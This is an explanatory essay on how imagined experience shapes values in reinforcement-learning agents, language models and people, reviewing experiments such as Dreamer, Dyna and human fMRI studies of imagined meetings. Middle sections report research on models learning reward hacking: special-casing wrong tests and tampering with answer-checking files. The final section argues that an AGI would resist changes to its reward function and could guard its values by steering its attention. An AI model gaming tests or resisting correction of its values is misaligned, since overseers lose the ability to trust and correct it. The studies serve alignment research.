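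Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 used a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned offline. Its value function learned only from imagined events, so imagined experience can be enough to train one.

The value still came originally from real rewards. Dreamer 4's designers gave it recordings of other players, along with the rewards those players had earned, and it learned to predict rewards from this data. That training, which Byrnes doesn't get from reading about cocaine, let the agent value a diamond it had never mined.

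### Errors in the model become errors in the values

An agent that learns from imagined events will also learn from events that could never happen. It can imagine a state it has never visited, or cannot reach, and treat an arbitrary guess about that state as evidence about a real one. Aminmansour and colleagues call the result a hallucinated value.

They demonstrated this with BorderWorld, a grid of 42 by 42 squares with a reward of 1 at a goal in the centre. The agent can never enter the squares around the edge. But a neural network that has learned that going west moves the agent one square to the left is likely to predict the same move next to the edge, where it would put the agent in a square it can't enter. The researchers added this mistake by hand to an otherwise perfect model and gave every square a starting value of 1.

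With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that imagines stepping into the wall gives that step a value of 0.9, because it brings no reward but seems to lead to a square worth 1. The correct value of a square ten steps from the goal is about 0.39. The agent therefore prefers to step into the wall. It can't find out that the square inside the wall is worthless, because it can never go there.

The researchers ran five versions of Dyna for 250,000 steps, averaging each over 30 runs. The three versions that allowed imagined squares to change the values of real ones improved a little and then stalled, while the other two did much better. A map of the three versions' values after 100,000 steps showed high values along the border, far from the only reward.

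Those two ran the model backwards, starting from a square the agent had really reached and imagining which squares could have come before it. The imagined square took its value from the real one, so a mistake about the wall made only the value of a square inside the wall wrong.

BorderWorld was built to cause trouble, so the researchers also tried three standard tasks in which the agent learned its model from 100,000 recorded steps, with no errors added. In two of them, a catching game and a grid with puddles, all three versions that learned from imagined states did worse than Q-learning, which doesn't imagine anything. In the third, balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three did better than Q-learning. Whether an imperfect imagination helps or harms the agent therefore depends on the task.

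The researchers tested whether continued learning would fix the problem by updating the model every 32 steps. This helped some versions, but those that learned from imagined states still did worse in general. The paper suggests one reason why such errors could last. An agent that wrongly imagines a place is good will go there and may discover its mistake, but one that wrongly imagines a place is bad will stay away and collect no evidence. A person who imagines that every party will be humiliating, and never goes to one, is in the same position.

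Dreamer also updates its values towards imagined states and succeeds, so the practice is not always disastrous. Starting each imagined sequence from a recorded moment and keeping it short probably helps. Dreamer 4's designers also changed the form of its predictions, because small errors could build up as the model generated long videos frame by frame. A person who has been imagining revenge for ten years has no obvious equivalent of these safeguards.

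### What these agents cannot imagine

Someone else chose the tasks for the agents described so far. Dreamer 4 can do more than one task, but it receives the current one as an input, and the rewards it predicts depend on that input. The value function learns how to pursue the task but cannot change it.

Hafner and colleagues also built Dreamer 4 so that its world-model has no access to the task, to stop the model from confusing the effects of actions with the effects of goals. The model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a certain action, regardless of the agent's goal. As a result, the agent cannot imagine a future in which it has a different goal, as Gandhi does when he thinks "if I took this pill, I would want to kill people". It has no concept of its own values that could acquire a valence, so it has no reason to protect them.

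These agents also do not decide what to think about in the way a person does. Dyna's original version picks states at random, and Dreamer starts from moments in its records. In Byrnes's model of the brain, valence has a large influence on what the learner imagines next. Dreamer has a weak form of this, because its actor picks the imagined actions and so the sequences tend towards whatever the actor already favours. However, the actor cannot prevent a sequence from starting.

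### Training a language model on its own reasoning

Language models have a concept of values in the sense that they can write about them at length, but they aren't brain-like learners. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that most of their abilities come from imitating human text, and that this is unlike anything people do. People imitate because they want to, so you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, and less likely if someone you despise does. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to produce the next word only because that word came next in the text, without any desire to imitate.

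Developers can train a language model on its own written reasoning and then look for changes in its behaviour. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) did this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* to test whether a model could learn a bad habit from its reasoning when every final answer in the training data was honest.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received simple programming problems, each with a set of tests for the program to pass, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails this test. To pass it, the model has to add a special rule that returns the wrong answer for those numbers. Adding such a rule is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

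The researchers first collected solutions with an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it needed special rules. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time. They let it try each problem up to ten times and kept only the honest solutions. Another language model judged which were honest, and Azarbal checked many by hand, removing two or three dishonest ones that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction deleted, so the model's reasoning appeared to respond to an ordinary request.

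After this training, the model cheated significantly more often than the baseline on new problems of the same type. A control model trained on the same honest answers, with the instruction left in as the only difference, cheated less than before.

The effect probably comes from the reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of the honest examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In the smallest-number problem, it wrote that it could add a workaround for the wrong tests, then wrote the correct program anyway. The instruction explains why the model would bring up a workaround, so training on the same reasoning with the instruction removed teaches the model to bring up workarounds unprompted.

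The researchers also tested whether the effect could be explained by subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to that trait. They trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after ordinary training on the same examples, so the effect wasn't purely subliminal. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where subliminal learning may also have contributed.

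In the study's most striking comparison, training on honest examples with the instruction to cheat removed produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on nothing but cheats. This is also the study's weakest comparison because, as a reader pointed out, the ordinary training kept the instruction, and that model could have learned only to follow it. The objection seems right, so the comparison makes the honest examples look more harmful than they were.

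Turner thinks the result supports a view he has argued since 2022, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, not only the final action. This is close to Byrnes's account of credit assignment. Another reader thought the experiment showed only that training makes the written reasoning more likely. On this reading, training may do so through whichever internal process is easiest, which need not be the one that originally produced the text.

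The model raised the possibility of cheating, didn't cheat, and became more inclined to cheat. This result may not apply to Gandhi, because the experiment had no value function and no reward during training. The researchers selected texts and trained the model to reproduce them. They also didn't compare reasoning that rejected cheating with reasoning that only mentioned it, although a reader suggested doing so. Clear rejections might have made the model less inclined to cheat.

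Azarbal and colleagues agreed with readers that it would be valuable to train on the answers alone, which would show how much of the effect came from the reasoning. They found the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

### Changing the frame of a training example

Adding an instruction during training might contain a habit, since deleting one can spread it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model did both on other subjects too. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, without changing the answers, and removed it after training, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

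The method also works on broader traits. Training a model to write insecure code can make it hostile to people in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the hostility, and the model still learned to write insecure code. Adding a sentence that described code with subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical sentence that didn't mention the errors did not.

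Tan and colleagues propose an explanation based on surprise. If the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, the answer is not surprising, so training on it changes the model little. This is similar to blocking in animals.

To test the idea, they taught a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that a character called Bob answers in Spanish and a character called Alice answers in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. The sentence "You are Bob" protected the model from learning to answer in Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish did. "You are Alice" also reduced the learning of capitals, but much less than an explicit instruction about capitals did. The researchers could not fully explain the difference.

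*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) examined the method in more detail by training the same model on answers that express an "evil" personality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained model scored 91.7 for evil without protection and 31.6 when each training example began with one of three instructions to be evil. Stronger versions of the method prevented almost all of the change but also stopped the model from learning a harmless habit, writing in capitals, from the same data.

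The protection depends on the content of the added instruction. Random sentences left 97% of the evil in place, and neutral instructions left 95%. Any distinctive sentence should have worked if the model were simply learning to be evil only when it saw the added instruction, as a dog might learn to sit only for one person. The instructions to be evil also made the training text easier for the model to predict, as the surprise explanation requires. However, Grant and colleagues do not think they have the whole mechanism. They identified a change in the training signal along the direction in the network that corresponds to "evil", but the instructions still protected the model when the researchers removed that part of the signal.

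The protection worked much better on traits that the model did not yet have. When the model was already strongly evil and the researchers kept training it on evil answers, the three instructions lowered its score by only 0.7 points compared with unprotected training. One fixed instruction worked better on a moderately evil model, but still lowered a score of 34 by only about 9 points. So the framing of an example affects what a model learns from it, but reframing does little to undo what the model has learned.

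Both of these studies trained models to copy finished texts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which is closer to how a brain-like learner acquires values. Two small models did arithmetic puzzles in which they could cheat by tampering with the file that checked their answers. During training, each request ended with a sentence about passing the test, and the models cheated nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed that sentence, the cheating almost disappeared. Although the models had been rewarded for cheating throughout, they had evidently learned to associate it with the sentence.

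*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a related method that labels training examples by how the trainers will evaluate them. The hope is that a model trained under weak supervision will behave well when given a label that stands for stronger supervision. The paper's two experiments are deliberately small and offer only initial evidence.

A habit that training has contained in this way is still present. Tan and colleagues found that instructions about writing code, which had not appeared in training, could still bring out the broad hostility in models the method was supposed to protect. Even without such instructions, those models gave hostile answers in rare cases.

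Something similar may happen when people imagine things. A novelist who spends a year imagining a murderer's thoughts knows that the thoughts are for a novel. If people learned as these models do, that knowledge could limit how much the imagining changed the novelist. Experiments on language models can't establish whether it does, because the mechanism in people may be quite different, but researchers could study people imagining things with and without such an explanation.

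### Reasoning that leaves the weights alone

All of the changes described above came from training. A released model's reasoning can also alter its behaviour, but only within the conversation, because its weights stay the same. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, a workshop abstract, reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini can learn to game a task by reflecting repeatedly on their earlier attempts in the context window. The models had not been trained on such tasks.

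In the terms used for brain-like learners, this is more like a new plan or a passing mood than a value change. The behaviour may be just as bad while it lasts, but nothing remains in the model once the text is gone. On Byrnes's account, a brain has no separation like the one between the model and its text.

Developers can remove the separation by saving what a model writes and training on it later, as Azarbal and colleagues did. An instruction to cheat affected GPT-4o-mini's reasoning only while the instruction was in use, but training the model on that reasoning gave it a lasting tendency to cheat. A company that trained each new version of its model on the previous version's conversations could do the same unintentionally, even if it removed every conversation that ended badly.

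## Experiments on imagination and preference in people

On Byrnes's account, the brain learns from a thought while the person is having it, so people can't keep their thoughts out of their learning the way a company can leave its model's reasoning out of the next training run. Psychologists can test this by asking people to imagine different things about acquaintances or places they felt neutral about, then checking whether their preferences have diverged.

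*Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025) reports perhaps the most direct test. Fifty people chose between acquaintances and imagined meeting them while a scanner recorded their brain activity. One person was excluded for falling asleep, which left 49.

### Imagined meetings with acquaintances

Each participant listed 90 people they knew and rated how much they liked the last 30, because people tend to name their favourites first. The researchers then picked six acquaintances the participant felt neutral about. Two "lucky" acquaintances would appear mostly in pleasant scenes, and two "unlucky" ones mostly in neutral or unpleasant scenes. The other two did not appear in the task and served as a baseline.

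On each of 96 trials, the participant saw the names of one lucky and one unlucky acquaintance and picked the one they thought more likely to bring a pleasant scene. Lucky acquaintances brought one 80% of the time and unlucky ones 30%. The computer then displayed a sentence describing the scene, such as the acquaintance sending birthday wishes or returning a borrowed bicycle broken. The participant imagined the scene for eight seconds and rated how pleasant it had felt.

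Every participant chose the lucky acquaintances more than half the time. This follows from the test statistic of 1,225, the highest possible for 49 people. But these choices are weak evidence of a change in values. The participants were trying to find pleasant scenes, so they could have learned that the computer attached nicer sentences to Sally's name without feeling any differently about her.

The liking ratings are better evidence. After the task, participants liked the lucky acquaintances more than before, relative to the baseline pair. Their liking for the unlucky ones did not change significantly. The effect size was 0.87 for the choices (about the maximum for this kind of test), 0.49 for the increase in liking, and 0.37 for the difference between lucky and unlucky acquaintances. These figures reflect how consistently people shifted rather than how far, so a small change shared by nearly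 everyone could produce a large effect size.

People who chose the lucky acquaintances more often tended to show a larger increase in liking for them (a correlation of 0.40). Dabas and colleagues take this as a sign that both measures reflect the same change in value.

However, the participants decided whom to imagine, and they mostly picked the lucky acquaintances. Choosing those people more often, or spending more time thinking about them, might increase liking even if the scenes had no effect. Comparing them with the baseline pair can't rule this out, because participants neither imagined nor chose that pair during the task. An earlier experiment from the same group avoids the problem, using places instead of people.

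### The learning rule that fitted best

Dabas and colleagues compared five explanations of how people made their choices from one trial to the next. They scored each on how well it predicted the choices, with a penalty for every adjustable number.

| Model | What drives the next choice | Average score (lower is better) | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | Prediction errors | 62.2 | 32 |
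| Combined | Prediction errors and repetition | 64.5 | 6 |
| Choice kernel | Repeating earlier choices | 73.0 | 11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Staying after a reward, switching after none | 111.5 | 0 |
| Null | No learning | 135.0 | 0 |

The Rescorla-Wagner model, named after two psychologists who studied animal learning, is simpler than temporal-difference learning because it has no term for the next thought:

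new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The reward was the participant's pleasantness rating, which the researchers reduced to 1 or 0. Every acquaintance's value started at 0.5. If α is 0.1, one pleasant scene raises the value to 0.55, and an unpleasant scene after that lowers it to 0.495. With enough trials, a lucky acquaintance's value would hover around 0.8 and an unlucky one's around 0.3, if participants' ratings matched the scenes.

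The combined model came a close second. It predicted the choices slightly better than the winning model, but it was penalized for having four adjustable parameters instead of two. A tendency to repeat earlier choices best explained the behavior of 11 people. So prediction errors probably drove much of the learning, but habit may have contributed.

The rule has the same form as Byrnes's version, in which the error is the difference between a reaction and the guess that preceded it. But the researchers measured only how pleasant the scene felt, so their data can't separate innate reactions from bootstrapping. For example, a birthday greeting might feel pleasant because it activates an innate social circuit, or because the person has learned to value birthday greetings.

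### Prediction errors in the scanner

The ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, responds to prediction errors when people receive real rewards such as juice or money. Dabas and colleagues used the fitted model to calculate a prediction error for each imagined scene, and found that activity in this region rose and fell with those errors.

The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex is active when people think about others. Its pattern of activity was more similar between two scenes about the same acquaintance than between scenes about different ones. Its activity also tracked the model's current value for the person the participant had chosen. When the prediction error was larger, activity in this region and the striatum was more closely linked. This is consistent with the striatum supplying an error signal that updates the cortex's representation of that person, but it does not show that activity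 in one region caused activity in the other.

The paper's title calls the prediction error endogenous, meaning that it comes from within. This is only partly true of the experiment, because participants didn't know which scene the computer would give them to imagine. A sentence about a broken bicycle is a surprise from outside, even if the bicycle is imaginary.

The researchers tried to show that both the sentence and the imagining mattered. A response lasting the whole eight seconds fitted activity in the striatum better than a brief reaction when the sentence appeared. They also used a pattern of brain activity identified by another team to estimate how vividly people were imagining. In scenes with lucky acquaintances, more vivid imagining went with stronger feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

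The experiments provide fairly good evidence that a feeling produced by imagination can serve as the reward in a prediction error. They are less informative about a person daydreaming alone, who supplies both the expectation and the event. Daydreamers can presumably surprise themselves sometimes, for example when they start imagining a party with dread and the imagined party goes well, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

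The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, so the study can't show that dopamine carried the error. *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* reports a related experiment in which people imagined some options after taking L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, and others after taking a placebo. Among the options they later selected, 79% of participants expected more pleasure from those they had imagined on L-DOPA. A control group that took a placebo both times showed no such difference between sessions, and the drug showed no effect on options that people rejected.

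The paper suggests that dopamine affects predictions of pleasure, not necessarily the pleasure itself. In this report's terms, the drug seems to have changed the valence of a thought about the future. If ordinary bursts of dopamine do the same, imagining an outcome could change how attractive it seems later.

### Why the unpleasant scenes did so little

The participants liked the unlucky acquaintances about as much at the end as at the start, although the Rescorla-Wagner model implies that unpleasant scenes should lower an acquaintance's value. Dabas and colleagues offer three possible reasons for this mismatch.

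First, people imagined scenes with the unlucky acquaintances less vividly, which may have weakened any feelings that could drive learning. Second, many of the "bad" scenes were merely dull. The researchers had tested 129 sentences on a separate group of 107 people and sorted them into 67 pleasant ones and 62 that ranged from neutral to unpleasant. Third, repeatedly imagining a person might increase liking for them whatever happens in the scene, just as people can come to like a tune more by hearing it repeatedly. This could have cancelled out the effect of the unpleasant scenes.

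The choice task may be a fourth reason. Once participants had learned to avoid the unlucky acquaintances, they rarely imagined them, so they had few unpleasant scenes to learn from.

Roland Benoit's experiment did not find that imagination can make things seem worse, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences acknowledges in *Your brain on imagination* (2025), its press release about the study. Benoit, the senior author, nevertheless says in the release, "You can paint the world black just by imagining it." A 2019 study by Mueller, Sperl and Panitz, cited by Dabas and colleagues, gives this claim some support. In that study, unpleasant mental images created a new conditioned fear, so imagination can apparently make something seem worse if the image is bad enough.

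People may also differ in how much they learn from good and bad outcomes. Dabas and colleagues cite a review which found that people with mood and anxiety disorders learn faster from bad outcomes. They also cite preliminary evidence that people high in neuroticism learn less from pleasant imagined outcomes. Someone with both tendencies could come to dislike an acquaintance after a month of imagined quarrels, even though the average participant in this experiment would not.

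Imagining a bad thing can also make it less frightening. In exposure therapy, a patient faces something they fear until the fear subsides, as Burns did on his ladder. According to the press release, people can get similar results by imagining what they fear. The release gives no figures, but the claim fits Byrnes's explanation of the ladder. If learning starts only when the body calms down, someone who stops thinking about a fear at its most frightening moment never gets the evidence that contradicts it.

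### Places where people imagined a friend

In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations* (Benoit, Paulus and Schacter, 2019), participants had no control over what they imagined. They listed 100 familiar places and 150 people, including 100 people they liked a lot and 20 they strongly disliked, and rated each place and person on a nine-point scale. The researchers then took 28 places each participant felt neutral about and randomly paired half with liked people and half with disliked people.

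In the scanner, participants imagined meeting each person at the paired place. They imagined each meeting three times, in more detail each time, so they spent equal time on places paired with liked and disliked people. Afterwards, they rated the places again.

Places that participants had paired with liked people gained more than places paired with disliked people. The effect size was 0.87, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. This is a different measure from the 0.87 in the acquaintance study, and it has no maximum. The result comes from only 18 of the 30 participants, because the researchers excluded two for falling asleep and ten for moving their heads too much.

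The team then ran a preregistered repeat of the experiment outside the scanner with 30 new people. They got the same result, with an effect size of 0.69. In the first experiment, the liked people had been more familiar to the participants than the disliked ones, and the second experiment corrected this flaw. The repeat makes the basic finding fairly secure, although the same researchers ran both experiments.

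Participants spent equal time imagining each scene, so more exposure can't explain why a café gained more from an imagined friend than from an imagined enemy. This also removes the main doubt about the acquaintance study. The experiment never had participants meet the friend at the café, and they chose neither the café nor the friend. The scenes differed in the feeling that came with them.

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the bottom of the front of the brain, was more active when participants imagined a person they liked more. Greater activity also predicted a larger increase in liking for the place, even after the researchers accounted for how much participants liked the person. Benoit and colleagues suggest that this extra activity is a prediction error, a signal that being in the place felt better than expected. They did not fit a learning model to the data, but the 2025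 study later took their suggestion further.

We would expect this result if credit goes to whatever is active when the error arrives. The café was part of the same thought as the friend, and it gained value because the thought as a whole was pleasant. It did so even though the participants presumably knew that the friend had nothing to do with the café's merits.

Ratings of places paired with disliked people also rose, though by less. If the imagined meetings were unpleasant and learning depended only on that, those ratings should have fallen. Benoit and colleagues suggest that exposure may have raised the ratings of all the places, and note that they had no baseline for comparison.

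Another possible reason for the rise is that the researchers chose only places with neutral ratings. If people generally like the places they visit, a place they happen to rate as neutral one day is likely to get a slightly higher rating the next time, even without any imagining in between. The 2025 experiment guarded against this by having participants rate the baseline acquaintances both times too. Neither explanation affects the difference between the two sets of places, since the researchers paired places with people at random.

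### Pursuing an imagined path

A change in what people like may not change what they do. *Imaginative Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examined this with a series of tasks in which people made successive decisions to earn rewards. Imagining a path made people more likely to take it, even when another path was better. This bias was related to how optimistic people were about the rewards on the imagined path, and it became much weaker when they received feedback about the path's actual rewards.

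A reinforcement-learning model reproduced the effect by adding a bonus to imagined rewards. This matters because ordinary bootstrapping can't create value. In the first cake example, rehearsal could not raise the value of phoning the bakery above 0.72. If each rehearsal also added an imaginary bonus of 0.1, the value of phoning would approach 0.82, which is more than the 0.8 that the cake itself is worth. The person would then be keener on the plan than its outcome justified. (The bonus in this example is invented, and the one that fitted people's choices could be larger or smaller.)

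The effect of feedback suggests that people can easily correct this kind of error when they try the path and see the result. Someone who daydreams about revenge or fame may never get that chance. The people in the experiments also knew little about the paths beyond what they learned in the task, and someone who knows a subject well might be less easily misled.

The bias also extends to personal decisions. *Imagine Before You Decide* reports two studies in which imagining an option made people more likely to choose it over one they had not imagined, an effect that was small but statistically significant. Imagining also affected choices in three controlled laboratory experiments, where the options were matched for how much people liked them at the start. The paper suggests a feedback loop in which people choose what they imagine, and this reinforces their preferences. The claim that preferences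 are reinforced needs separate evidence, because choosing something once does not prove that the person values it more afterwards.

### Replay while resting

People sometimes imagine things without meaning to. During rest or sleep, the brain sometimes reactivates patterns from earlier experiences. Neuroscientists call this replay, and it resembles the imagined steps that Dyna takes between actions.

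In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with a game in which 24 people played thieves searching buildings for money. From a starting room, they could go left or right into one of two further rooms, each with two places to look. They first learned which route paid the most.

Next, the players practised only in the two further rooms, with three 30-second rests during this phase. In half the games, the amounts of money in those rooms changed so that the other first move became the better one. Finally, the researchers returned the players to the starting room and asked for their first move four times, without showing them where it led. To choose correctly, players had to combine what they had learned earlier about which move led to which room with what they had just learned about how much each room paid.

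On average, players switched to the better move when the amounts had changed and kept to the old one when the amounts had stayed the same. The starting room had a different type of picture from the other rooms, for example a face instead of a landscape, so a computer program could search each player's brain activity during the rests for signs of that room. The researchers ignored the first ten seconds of each rest, in case activity was left over from the game.

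Players whose brain activity showed stronger signs of the starting room during rests were more likely to switch moves later, with a correlation of 0.54. In the games where nothing had changed, the correlation was −0.13, so replay did not simply make people more likely to switch in general. In several brain areas, stronger responses to surprising amounts of money were associated with more replay and more switching. Later versions of Dyna similarly give priority to replaying surprising experiences.

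The evidence has weaknesses. A correlation across 24 people is imprecise, and people who pay closer attention might both replay more and switch more without one causing the other. The program could detect only that a player's brain was representing a face, not which face. When the researchers analyzed games with fixed and variable amounts of money separately, the difference between changed and unchanged games wasn't statistically significant in either type of game.

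Experiments that interfere with the process give better evidence about causes. Gershman, Markman and Otto had earlier used the same kind of test in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*. Momennejad and colleagues cite them for the finding that changes to rest periods affect how well people combine what they have learned. If people did all their planning when they chose, the rests should matter much less.

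Replay may be better suited to slow changes than fast ones. The results in *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* appear to conflict with earlier ones linking offline replay to greater changes in behaviour. According to the paper, differences between the tasks may explain this. In the earlier studies, several minutes passed between learning something new and acting on it, while the paper's task required people to adapt from one trial to the next.

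The money in these games was worth the same to the players throughout, so the games changed only the value of a way of getting it. It is also hard to tell whether a player's stored value for going left had changed or the player had just made a new plan. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, tried to measure stored values separately by asking about something that no sensible plan would use.

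In one task, people chose between two coloured shapes. The colour they chose determined which of two second choices they would probably face, with the likelier one following 70% of the time and the other 30%. The shape made no difference, and the researchers told participants so. Participants still rated shapes as more rewarding if they had chosen them just before a reward.

The ratings also depended on people's knowledge of the colours. A reward raised a shape's rating more when it followed the common outcome than when it followed the rare one. Doody and colleagues compare this to carrying an umbrella on a summer's day when it unexpectedly pours. A simple learner would become keener on carrying an umbrella in summer, but a learner with a good world-model would take into account that summer rain is unusual and become keener on carrying one in winter, even though it had just carried one in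 summer.

In the 26 people the researchers analysed, this knowledge had an effect of 5.5 percentage points on their index, compared with 8.8 for reward alone. The effect disappeared when the researchers did not explain the task's structure. So the world-model seems to influence which features gain value, as well as which plans people make. This result calls for caution, partly because the researchers kept asking people to rate shapes that had no correct rating, and people who have to give a rating may work one out on the spot. Additional analyses found no sign that they did this by planning ahead.

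### Choosing without getting anything

If people come to value what they choose, making a decision could change their values before they experience any result. A simple way to test this is to ask people to rate several items, have them choose between two they rated equally, and then have them rate the items again. The rating of the chosen item usually rises, and that of the rejected item falls.

The gap between someone's ratings of two items can grow after they choose between them, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose someone rates two mugs at 5, but the ratings are a little imprecise and their true liking is 5.5 for the blue mug and 4.5 for the green one. They will probably choose the blue mug. If they then rate both mugs more accurately, the gap will grow from 0 to 1. The choice will seem to have caused this change, when it only revealed a preference that the first ratings missed.

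Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories*, used a design that is much less open to this objection. Participants learned that six Japanese characters stood for three foods, one they liked a lot, one they liked moderately and one they liked little. Each food had two characters, or twins. Participants then repeatedly chose between a character for the food they liked most and a character for the food they liked moderately, without seeing or receiving any food. The twins of these two characters did not appear at this stage.

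Afterwards, people chose between all the possible pairs of characters. In the first experiment, with 40 people, they preferred the character they had been choosing to its twin, although both stood for the same food. They were also less likely to choose the character they had been rejecting than its twin. Because the foods differed in value, people's original choices depended mostly on the food rather than on a liking for the character's shape.

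A second experiment with another 40 people paired the middle food with the worst one, so people now chose the middle character. This time, preference for it rose relative to its twin. In a third experiment, with 44 people, the middle character competed equally often with a better and a worse one, and preference for it relative to its twin neither rose nor fell. Exposure can't explain this pattern, since it would have shifted preference for chosen and rejected characters in the same direction.

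Luettgau and colleagues think the cause lies in memory. Choosing a character brings its food strongly to mind, which strengthens the connection between them. A rejected character brings its food to mind only moderately, and they propose that moderately active memories become weaker. The model that best fitted people's choices used "fictive" prediction errors, which came from people's own decisions even though no food was delivered. The ordinary temporal-difference rule would not predict the weakening, because it treats the thought of a rejected option like any other thought.

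People might instead have learned a simple rule, such as "pick this character". A fourth experiment tested this by comparing two characters that people had chosen about equally often. During learning, one had appeared with the good food 80% of the time and the other 20%. People preferred the 80% character, which a simple rule can't explain. For the rejected characters, the corresponding difference was too small to be reliable, so people may still have learned a rule to avoid them.

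Since people mostly choose what they already prefer, an effect like this would tend to strengthen existing preferences. It could help keep an agent's values stable, but it would strengthen a preference that began as a mistake too. It might also partly explain why participants came to like the lucky acquaintances more, since they chose those acquaintances repeatedly.

### From neutral acquaintances to strong values

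The experiments on acquaintances and places started with ones that people neither liked nor disliked, which makes a change easier to detect. Almost any pleasant scene is better than someone expects from an acquaintance they feel neutral about, so the error is positive. The experiments therefore don't test the prediction that a pleasant daydream can make its object less attractive, as with the imagined mouthful of cake, because that prediction applies to things people already love.

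The acquaintance study could not have shown whether imagination makes strong likings more moderate. The researchers reduced each rating to 1 or 0, so a scene that counted as pleasant could only raise the value in their model, however mild the pleasure. A better test would ask people to imagine their favourite food or their closest friend, and would compare each feeling with what the person expected. It might reveal this effect.

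The increase was specific to particular acquaintances and places, so a general good mood can't explain it. But researchers collected the second ratings soon after the imagining, and the increase may have faded by the following week. The murder-pill argument concerns values that last, so the shift would count as a value change in that sense only if it survived sleep, other thoughts and a real encounter with the person.

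The situations participants imagined, such as an acquaintance with a broken bicycle, are also very different from one that would test Gandhi's refusal to kill. None of the participants imagined doing something they believed was wrong, so the experiments did not measure whether imagining it would make them more willing to do it. A moral commitment may be supported by a promise, a religious belief or the expectations of friends, unlike a mild liking for a café. Experience may also be less likely to correct it, because most people who imagine a murder never find out how they would feel about committing one.

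## Can an agent protect its values by choosing what to think about?

If people come to like a café by imagining a friend there, someone who knew this could picture good company in places they have to visit anyway, and refuse to picture anything that might weaken a commitment they care about. This would be attention steering, which means choosing which thoughts to pursue, drop or never begin. To protect its values this way, an agent needs a motive for keeping them and some influence over what it learns from its own thoughts. Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner can have both.

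### Preferences about preferences

People can think about their own preferences, and in Byrnes's model the value function rates these thoughts like any others. A parent can therefore be glad to care about their children and find it repellent to imagine no longer caring. Byrnes told a reader that he would feel some motivation not to read nihilist philosophy books if he thought they might stop him caring about his children's welfare.

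Another reader's example of a video game explains how this is consistent with his indifference to cocaine, even though a loving parent has no experience of losing interest in their children either. A player who has never met a particular enemy will still avoid it after learning that it is deadly, because winning already has a high valence and dying would prevent it. So learning that something threatens what an agent already values will motivate it, even though learning that something would bring a lot of reward may not. The reader concluded that an AGI would resist most changes to its reward function, and Byrnes agreed that this was true of any AGI with preferences about the future.

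*The technical alignment problem* applies the idea to an AGI whose designers want it to obey the law. The AGI might value obeying the law but dislike having that value, which would give it a motive to remove the value. Byrnes thinks an AGI that values obeying the law will usually also like having that value. Wanting to obey the law mainly leads to obeying it, and an agent that wants to obey the law will tend to favour whatever helps it do so, including its own desire to obey.

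People often want preferences that conflict with the ones they have. Someone who finds Brussels sprouts bitter may want to be the kind of person who eats them. Byrnes thinks such conflicts almost always come from pride or shame about how other people see us. An agent with such a conflict would use attention steering to change its values, so the technique protects only the values an agent likes having. An agent also learns which values it likes having, and further learning can change this.

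Examining one's preferences can change them too. Byrnes describes a prize with three options: five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five ordinary ones. Some people might prefer the second option to the first because it has more plates, the third to the second because its plates are nicer on average, and the first to the third because lovely plates are better than ordinary ones. As far as he knows, nobody has run this exact experiment. He thinks people who notice that their preferences are circular tend to revise them to be consistent, and he expects AGIs to do the same. An agent that inspected its values to protect them might therefore revise some of them, probably with its own approval.

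### Indirect control over credit assignment

Byrnes thinks people can influence credit assignment indirectly, through what they choose to think about. In his model, the part of the brain that produces thoughts has no direct control over the predictors that trigger tears, and he presumes that it has none over credit assignment either. He once cried when his boss yelled at him, although he very much did not want to, but he can bring on a few tears by picturing shivering kittens. Similarly, someone who hates a thing and wants to like it can't just decide to, but with enough planning and self-awareness they could probably manage it by thinking the right thoughts at the right time.

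A reluctant runner might deliberately think about the run while enjoying the hot shower afterwards. If credit for a pleasant surprise goes to whatever thoughts are active at the time, some of it should go to running.

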